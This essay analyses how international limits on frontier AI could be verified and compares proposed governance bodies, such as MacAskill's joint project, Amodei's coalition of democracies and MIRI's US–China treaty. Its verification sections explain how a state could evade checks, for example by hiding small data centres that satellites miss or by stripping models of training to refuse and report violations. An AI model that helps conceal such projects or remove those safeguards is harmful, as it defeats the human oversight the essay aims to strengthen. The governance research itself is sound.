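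Rotblat acknowledged the common view that citizens' reporting would fail in dictatorships, and answered it with the example of Iraq. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat it as a suspected violator and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and inspectors would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation. This answers only part of the objection, because an office helps only if people can enter it without the police finding out. Rotblat would also have disregarded anonymous reports, to guard against hoaxes, and in a police state that rule would deter almost everyone with genuine information from reporting it.

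Critics have also objected to who does the monitoring. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, notes that most non-governmental groups that analyse satellite images and public records are in the United States and western Europe. They tend to study countries that their own governments already distrust, and they treat secrecy as a sign of guilt. Governments elsewhere may see this as disguised intelligence work. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered a clause based on Rotblat's idea but did not agree on it.

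### Do democracies keep arms-control promises better?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) points out that few studies explain why governments break arms-control treaties. The question is hard to study partly because governments choose which treaties to join. If democracies sign only what they already intend to do, they will have a good record even if signing never changes their behaviour.

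Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) studied states that were actively pursuing nuclear weapons and distinguished governments that joined the NPT and cheated from those that stayed outside. They argue that democracies are more likely to stay outside because their leaders face stronger constraints at home, and their statistical tests support this. The best-known cases fit the pattern. India and Israel, both democracies, never joined, while Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea pursued weapons as members.

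This evidence suggests that a democracy is more likely to keep an agreement it signs, but not necessarily that it will act more safely. Israel and India still acquired nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American government that wanted to race ahead in AI might refuse to sign a limit rather than sign and cheat.

Researchers have few cases to study and can count only discovered violations. If autocracies hide theirs better, the true difference between them and democracies is larger than the recorded one. Survey experiments avoid self-selection because researchers can assign scenarios at random. Schmid's *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* describes one with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries. But officials' answers about ordinary policy may be a poor guide to what a leader does with a secret laboratory.

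### AI checks that do not need an open society

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification that governments could use to check limits on AI. Each might eventually detect violations largely by itself. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

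The table combines these with methods from other surveys.

| Check | What the inspected state must allow | Does it need staff who can speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Nothing, for chips that foreign companies make; access to its factories, for its own | No |
| Satellite images | Nothing | No |
| Electricity records | Access to power companies' data | No |
| Inspectors, cameras and sensors in declared data centres | Entry and installation | No |
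| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Entry | No, but a tip may be necessary to find the site |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Partly, where it relies on human sources |
| Interviews | Private access to employees | Yes, though a nervous lie can also reveal something |
| Whistleblowing | Safe contact with the verifier | Yes |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including surveys by Akash Wasil and colleagues and by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Most of the proposals concentrate on monitoring known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because inspectors who remain uncertain could, in the worst case, have the whole facility switched off. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because one Taiwanese company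 makes almost all the most advanced processors and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Chinese factories would still need separate inspectors.

The weak point of verification is finding hidden data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

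Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they estimate that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the limit that governments agree. The time that a hidden site needs to reach a cap on training is roughly:

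Time = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second that each chip delivers)

The next table uses the same speed per chip as the earlier surveillance estimates, 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The caps come from published proposals.

| Cap on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's draft treaty) | 39 days | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 months | 39 days | 4 days |
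| 10²⁷ operations | 106 years | 11 years | 13 months |

A cap of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to verify from outside, since a cheat would need a very large site or a long time to break it. But someone could break MIRI's cap in under six weeks with a site that satellites would probably miss. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to lower any cap over time, and verification would increasingly depend on people.

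Verifying restrictions on AI research already depends on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. No satellite could find a computer that small. For covert projects, Scher ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence, interviews and search warrants.

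### How likely is an insider to talk?

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the builders, electricians and suppliers who might also notice something.

The Soviet experience makes these numbers less reassuring. If the secret programme employed an average of 30,000 to 65,000 people over 15 years, it produced one important defector per 450,000 to one million person-years, roughly. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have about one chance in a thousand, or less, of producing a defector each year. This estimate is crude because many Soviet employees knew little. At one virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. But a government could also divide up an AI project so that most engineers believed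 they were doing permitted work.

Companies are automating AI research, so a secret project might eventually need only a few trusted people, though it would still need staff to run the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government planning to cheat would presumably remove that training first, but the engineers who removed it would then know about the plan.

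Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes quickly, but a closed state can intimidate the participants. Intimidation doesn't work on sensors and secure chips, but Baker and colleagues judge that cheats could probably get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

### Whistleblower law in the United States, the European Union and China

| Place | Protection for AI workers in 2026 | Main gap for an international agreement |
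|---|---|---|
| United States | California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. | It covers only some employees, and it doesn't protect people who disclose classified information to foreigners. |
| European Union | The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, and an employer that punishes one of them must prove that it had another reason. | It leaves national security and classified information to other laws. |
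| China | Various rules encourage people to report safety hazards and illegal conduct to Chinese authorities, sometimes for a reward. No general law protects whistleblowers. | Giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can bring a life sentence, and the government decides what counts as secret. |

A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would extend protection to AI workers across the United States. But the American and European rules mainly help people who report a company to their own government. They would do much less for someone who reported that government to an international agency, as verification requires. If the US government ran a secret training project, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about it could go to prison, as Vanunu did.

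The practical difference from China is still large. American engineers can resign and criticise their employers in public, and newspapers will print what they say. In China, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for a warning about a new virus that he had shared only with other doctors. An AI engineer there who took evidence of a secret project to foreign inspectors would risk far more.

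### What an open state gives away

If the United States and China accepted identical inspections, they would not learn equal amounts. Chinese analysts can already read American building permits, company accounts, court filings and interviews with former staff. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the race towards self-improving AI (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). Beijing could learn of this without espionage. American analysts have no comparable flow of information from Chinese laboratories.

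An open state reveals a great deal to a closed one before any inspector arrives, and learns little in return. Its own citizens are also more likely to catch it cheating. Inspections would reduce this imbalance by giving Washington the kind of information about China that Beijing mostly has already about the United States, so China has less to gain from them and more secrecy to lose. It might fear that a list of its data centres would help an enemy choose targets. A deal can fail if the inspections that would reassure one side would also expose the other to attack.

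A country that opens its facilities to outsiders may still not be believed. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it invited Soviet officials to see its former laboratories, and they dismissed the offer. According to Christopher Davis, they did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to abandon the weapons. Chinese leaders who assume that every great power has a secret AI project may likewise take an absence of American leaks to mean that the United States is hiding one.

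### Proposed remedies

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for reaching staff under surveillance. The inspected state would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls, where they could check their government's declarations against what they knew. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not give anyone away. Internet messages would be too dangerous, because the police might watch the room or control the computer.

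However, the state would choose whom to send and could leave out the people who knew most. Baker and colleagues answer that inspectors could compare the list with publications and normal staffing levels, and that impostors might reveal the deception. These safeguards would work better for well-known researchers than for a team that had worked in secret for years. The choice of building also cannot protect an employee whose parents and children remain within reach of the police.

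*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey by MIRI, suggests asylum for whistleblowers and interviews in neutral places. The UN tried something similar in November 2002, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and take their families out of Iraq. When the invasion began four months later, no scientist had left for an interview. A longer programme in a less tense period might do better, but people rarely leave their country for good to be interviewed.

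Money could persuade some insiders to report violations. Scher cites the American financial regulator, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect. Rewards and asylum can also attract liars. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, invented an account of mobile biological laboratories, which American officials used to justify the 2003 invasion. Inspectors should confirm a report independently before paying for it or accusing anyone.

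For suspected sites, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory and gives the inspected state no right to refuse. This rule is stronger than the quota of inspections agreed at Stockholm in 1986. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military site. An AI agency could carry out a few of these inspections every year as routine, so that a request would not amount to an accusation.

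Governments could also practise verification on exported chips before they negotiate a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which buyers could not do if they had smuggled those chips elsewhere. The paper rates this method as highly effective and less intrusive than on-site inspectors. However, the method only shows that the buyer still has the chips, not what the chips have been computing.

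Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for deterring cheating by making it risky and expensive. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and slow down when they appeared. The standard is sensible, but some of Wagman's warning signs, such as the share of AI research done by AI, are visible mainly to people inside the companies. The agency's founders could make private access to those people a technical condition of membership. China could accept this condition without holding elections, but it would have to exempt reports to the agency from its secrecy laws and convince its engineers that the exemption was real.

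## Proposed AI agencies: a coalition of democracies or a body with China

Researchers and company leaders have proposed several ways to govern frontier AI internationally. Some would start with a group of democracies because they worry about which governments will control very powerful systems. Others would include China from the beginning because they mainly want to stop dangerous projects, and China is one of the two countries most able to run them.

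### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill set out one of the most specific plans in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a note he describes as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Governments would jointly own a single project to build AGI and would hire companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

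The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. All nine are democracies, which MacAskill prefers because he expects democratic governments to reflect and compromise more when they decide how to use superintelligence. He also thinks a group of democracies is less likely than a single one to slide into dictatorship, because each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks.

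These reasons concern who should control a system that could dominate the world, and have little to do with whether a government would honour a limit on training. They also don't explain the choice of founders, which leaves out democracies such as France, India and Brazil. MacAskill picked countries for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry, so the founding group reflects political alignment and capability more than whether a country is a democracy.

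MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China isn't a founder either, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it. The draft treaty invites both to join later. Any government may join if it buys a share and accepts the rules, unless the existing members vote to exclude it.

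China would have little power inside the project, because votes depend on ownership.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

The United States could pass most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 per cent and could not block a decision on which the founders agreed.

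Companies get no votes, which could increase American control further. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes. The only limit on its control would then be that major decisions need the other founders' agreement.

MacAskill's proposal offers China a substantial benefit in the form of a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. In return, China would have to stop developing frontier AI independently and leave that work to a project that Washington largely controls. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants a mutual deal, which the United States would encourage with threats, but MacAskill's voting rules would keep China in second place however well the negotiations went.

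The precedent for the plan is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep at least 50.5 per cent. To get quick agreement on these terms, it promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Under the permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, any ITU member could join and the American share could not exceed 40 per cent. Intelsat never required members to be democracies, and Franco's Spain joined early.

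The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small because American satellites had a substantial lead and most countries that wanted a connection had no better option. China is only months behind in AI and already has its own organisation, WAICO, so it has less reason to accept junior membership. MacAskill's draft also promises permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But if the founders already had AGI by then, China would be negotiating from a much weaker position than today.

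MacAskill proposes safeguards in case a founding country becomes untrustworthy. All the founders would hold switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could assemble the model without two-thirds of them. If these safeguards worked, they would offer more protection than admitting only democracies, because they would still restrain a founder whose democracy later failed. Engineers would have to ensure that a government could not disable the switches after seizing the data centres.

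### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a broader case for starting with democracies. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He argues that if AI also lets governments repress their people more deeply, and perhaps permanently, it matters a great deal which countries are strongest.

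Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines, and deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate safety testing, defend each other and spread AI's economic benefits. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, such as letting courts and legislatures stop autonomous weapons, banning governments from using these weapons on their own people, and preventing agencies from getting around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk.

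The coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later welcome other countries that met its standards. Only the founding members would have to be democracies. The stated requirement for later members is closer to a human-rights condition, which a monarchy could in principle meet. The United States does not fully meet it now, because its agencies can still buy personal data in bulk. Amodei wants to close this loophole, but demanding that other countries make the change before the United States does would invite accusations of hypocrisy.

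Amodei gave China a larger role in the autumn, after becoming convinced that AI companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

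In a second essay, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three bills on chip exports. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on 6 December he opposed a full American pause unless China joined a global one. He called the chance of that "very low" but said "we should try".

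These positions are consistent if the slowdown among democracies is short. Suppose American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers, seven months behind, kept their pace. The Chinese would catch up after 14 months, and by then the slowdown would have set the Americans back seven months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but would still delay the Americans by only seven months before the Chinese caught up. Democracies cannot delay the frontier by more than their lead without losing that lead.

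Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make advanced models safe. On these figures, the democracies could not gain that much time alone unless export controls widened the gap or Chinese developers slowed down for lack of an American lead to follow. His own goal therefore probably depends on the third step, an agreement with China. (Anthropic would also benefit commercially from tighter controls on Chinese rivals, though that doesn't make the argument for them wrong.)

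Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, objects that a closed group would lack verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but overlooks the nuclear institutions designed for rivals as well as friends. Developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits, although many are more exposed to attacks because they have weak health systems and poor computer security.

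Ryan is right about verification. The nuclear example is less helpful on legitimacy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has broad membership but allows only five members to have nuclear weapons. Still, the treaty suggests that many governments will join an unequal agreement if they get security and useful technology from it. Ryan would start with a General Assembly process on verification and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

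Two other critics focus on how Amodei describes China. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser's 2026 letter to The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after being called authoritarian and a "grave danger". The letter cites research showing that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it, but admits that the study did not cover political leaders. Soviet leaders, however, signed arms agreements despite harsher criticism. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarian rule at home does not by itself threaten other countries. That is true, but Amodei is partly concerned about what such a government could do abroad with a decisive lead in AI.

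### Designs with only technical conditions

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country's laws and regulators met minimum safety standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. A government could therefore be certified without holding elections. Participating countries would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting AI chips to them.

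China might find it easier than many democracies to create the necessary licensing system. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* notes that China already reviews models before release to control their output, and could adapt this system to safety. It is uncomfortable that the staff and legal powers that enforce censorship would help China meet the technical condition. Certification would also rely on the Chinese regulator to report honestly on companies that its government wanted to succeed, so international inspectors would need to test models and visit data centres themselves.

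*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty with strict oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These conditions are technical, but if governments used the existing network of institutes, which has no Chinese member, China would be accepting orders from a body in which it has no say.

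MIRI gives China a much larger role. Under the agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research but leaves people free to use current, safe AI. They make verification central because they do not assume that the two governments trust each other. MIRI's researchers concede that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and give up America's lead, but they consider the present course more dangerous, both politically and technically.

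That judgement depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to escape control. People who think it very likely would accept China as a partner even if human rights suffered somewhat, while those who think it very unlikely would see MIRI's agreement as giving away an advantage over a repressive state. The details are also far from settled. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, describes many of the draft's numbers as guesses. It suggests that governments could negotiate inspection details separately, as each country does with the IAEA.

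The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly also argue for cooperation. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for each country. They base this on the two states' interests, whatever their form of government. They then propose how to govern the frontier in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026).

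A simple example shows what such an argument needs. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each country.

| | China restrains its developers | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains its developers** | 4 for each | US 0, China 3 |
| **The US races** | US 3, China 0 | 1 for each |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining its developers. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the United States, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better if *p* is above one half, and the same calculation applies to China. A country's form of government matters here only if it changes how likely the other side thinks that country is to restrain its developers. Inspections can also raise that estimate.

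If winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*. That is always more than the 4*p* from not racing, so each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power, which is a reason to set the value of winning high. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a winner could control the AI it had built. Inspections would still help in this case if they exposed cheating early enough for the other country to catch up, because racing alone would then bring a smaller reward.

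Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examine past cooperation between the two countries and argue that verification could make them willing to accept more safety commitments. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

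### How much each membership would cover

In 2025 Epoch AI studied about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the sample included only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since, but they are good enough to compare a coalition of democracies with a body that includes China.

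| Members | Computing power inside | Computing power outside |
|---|---|---|
| All democracies, including the US | 75–85% | 15–25% |
| The US and China only | 90% | 10% |
| All democracies and China | 90–100% | 0–10% |
| All democracies except the US | At most 10% | At least 90% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the remaining 10 per cent. Much of it is in democracies such as Japan and the EU countries, but Gulf monarchies have been building large data centres.

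A body of democracies that included the United States would cover most of the world's computing power and every developer that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. It would exclude Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, all of which would be covered if China joined. An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out a few smaller developers, such as France's Mistral. Anthropic, in an essay on how the AI competition might stand in 2028, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. The figures support the claim about the lead, but a limit on training also has to cover the developers in second place.

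Even if a body covered 95 per cent of the world's frontier chips, China could use the other 5 per cent to break such a limit and train a dangerous model. Export controls may have reduced China's share since 2025. If it is now only 5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, China has about 1 million. At the speed per chip assumed in the earlier estimates, these chips could together reach MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ operations in about 39 days. A single developer with a tenth of them would need about 13 months.

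The bottom row of the table matters because the United States might refuse to join or might one day fail a democracy test. In September 2026, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China took part. On the 2025 figures, all other countries combined had only a tenth of the computing power. They could still exert pressure through chip-making equipment, which the Netherlands and Japan supply, and through access to their markets.

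### Restricting development and sharing models

An agency that restricts development needs China's compliance, but not necessarily its membership. MacAskill proposes offering benefits to non-members "in good standing", meaning countries that verifiably stay below the training threshold and do not attack members. They would get limited access to the project's models, permission to trade AI products and a small share of the profits. Neither condition concerns elections or surveillance, so China could qualify for these benefits as a non-member.

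However, inspectors working for an organisation with an American majority would have to enter Chinese data centres to confirm this. China would surely prefer an agency in which it helped to appoint the inspectors and could send its own to American sites. It would have to be nearly as open under MacAskill's arrangement as under MIRI's, but would have much less control.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper Trager co-wrote, lists less intrusive monitoring as an advantage of a single international project. It also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a serious warning for MIRI's plan and any other limit on development. The paper concludes that it is too early to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is most feasible, and notes that a monopoly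 might erode national sovereignty.

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, objects to inclusive bodies on different grounds, arguing that they give autocracies influence over the rules. The disputes over surveillance standards at the ITU show that this is a real problem, though a mandate limited to large training runs would give China few opportunities to promote censorship. If decisions required consensus, China and the United States could each veto a lower training cap.

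CEPA's objection is stronger for an agency that distributes models, because members would also decide what those models may do. China might ask for systems that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings, or for fewer restrictions on police use. Amodei's human-rights condition suits such an agency much better than it suits a limit on training, because a government's promise not to use AI for repression would at least apply to the technology it receives.

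An article in Lawfare nevertheless suggests sharing frontier models with China. It argues that racing is too dangerous and that giving up advanced AI would mean losing its benefits. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the United States and China could give each other their best models and still keep them. If both sides always had equally good models, neither would need to fear that the other would soon gain a decisive lead.

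Sharing a model also carries risks beyond the expense of copying it. The Chinese police could use the same model to read private messages, and a model that finds flaws in software would help both countries attack others. Neither government could take back a copy after a dispute. The proposal is more convincing for defensive tools, such as a hosted service that repairs software, than for complete model weights. China could receive such a service without any political test, since better-protected Chinese hospitals and power stations would not threaten anyone.

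### Two tiers of membership

Founders could combine these approaches by creating two tiers of membership. The first would carry safety duties and be open to any state that met technical conditions. The second would share advanced systems among countries that also met a human-rights condition.

| | Safety core | Benefits tier |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Report large training runs, admit inspectors and keep to the common limit | The same, plus limits on surveillance that outsiders can check |
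| What members get | Inspection results from other countries, warnings of accidents, shared test methods and defensive services | Hosted frontier models, computing power and joint research |
| Position of China | Could join without changing its form of government | Would have to restrict its police and intelligence services |

The core would need its own rewards, because China would have little reason to join if the core offered only inspections while the benefits tier received all the useful technology. China's main reward would be a limit on American developers, which no Chinese policy can achieve alone. The limit must therefore apply equally to the benefits tier. If the democracies could keep building stronger models together while China stopped, the core would preserve their lead, and Salib's objection would apply again.

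Amodei's coalition would have to change to fit this design, because it would deny chips to adversaries, and China would probably demand some relief from export controls before accepting inspectors. Founders could allow sales of a limited number of chips to declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor them. Some of those chips might still serve the security services, so supporters of a strict human-rights condition would have to accept some extra repression in exchange for safety. Offering defensive services and medical models instead would carry less of this risk, but might not be enough to persuade Beijing.

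The United States could also have difficulty entering the benefits tier, even though it would supply most of the tier's models, because it would have to stop buying bulk data on its own citizens and accept outside checks. If the other members exempted it, they would repeat the double standard that has weakened the EU's human-rights clauses. A more workable rule might attach the condition to each shared system. For instance, a government that received a hosted model could agree to let the host log and block any use of the model for mass surveillance. The United States might accept that condition for a jointly owned system even if it refused to open its intelligence agencies to inspectors.

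A country that loses its place in the benefits tier should still have the same duties in the core. Otherwise, a government accused of repression could respond by expelling the inspectors. Treaty drafters could prevent this by putting inspections in a separate agreement, as the IAEA does.

Because the tiers are separate, China could accept the safety agreement and ignore the second tier, leaving western governments with less to bargain with over human rights than they had at Helsinki. WAICO might also supply developing countries with Chinese models on easier terms. A two-tier agency is therefore a poor means of changing how China treats its citizens. Its human-rights condition would mainly serve to keep the agency's own technology from making repression worse, a smaller aim that it could partly achieve.

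### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The United States and China have accepted at least one specific limit on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required no inspections, and neither country had to change its political system or slow its AI development.

American officials have been much less willing to accept an agency. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position would rule out Trager's organisation and probably MIRI's, however democratic the other members were. China's position paper of July 2026 stressed each country's right to choose its own digital path. This principle is hard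 to reconcile with a human-rights condition but leaves room for technical limits.

By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were preparing to discuss AI directly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American officials to use a dialogue planned for that month to discuss losing control of frontier models. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Direct talks suit an American government that dislikes international agencies, and they do not require China to meet any membership conditions.

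Other contacts between the United States and China were getting worse. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in them allowed American surveillance. American authorities were also moving to restrict the use of Chinese models. If each government suspects the other of spying through software, it will be even more cautious about monitoring equipment in its data centres. Engineers from both countries might have to design and inspect that equipment together.

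In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that cites the letter, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could do this before deciding whether to create an agency, and either could stop if the other refused verification.
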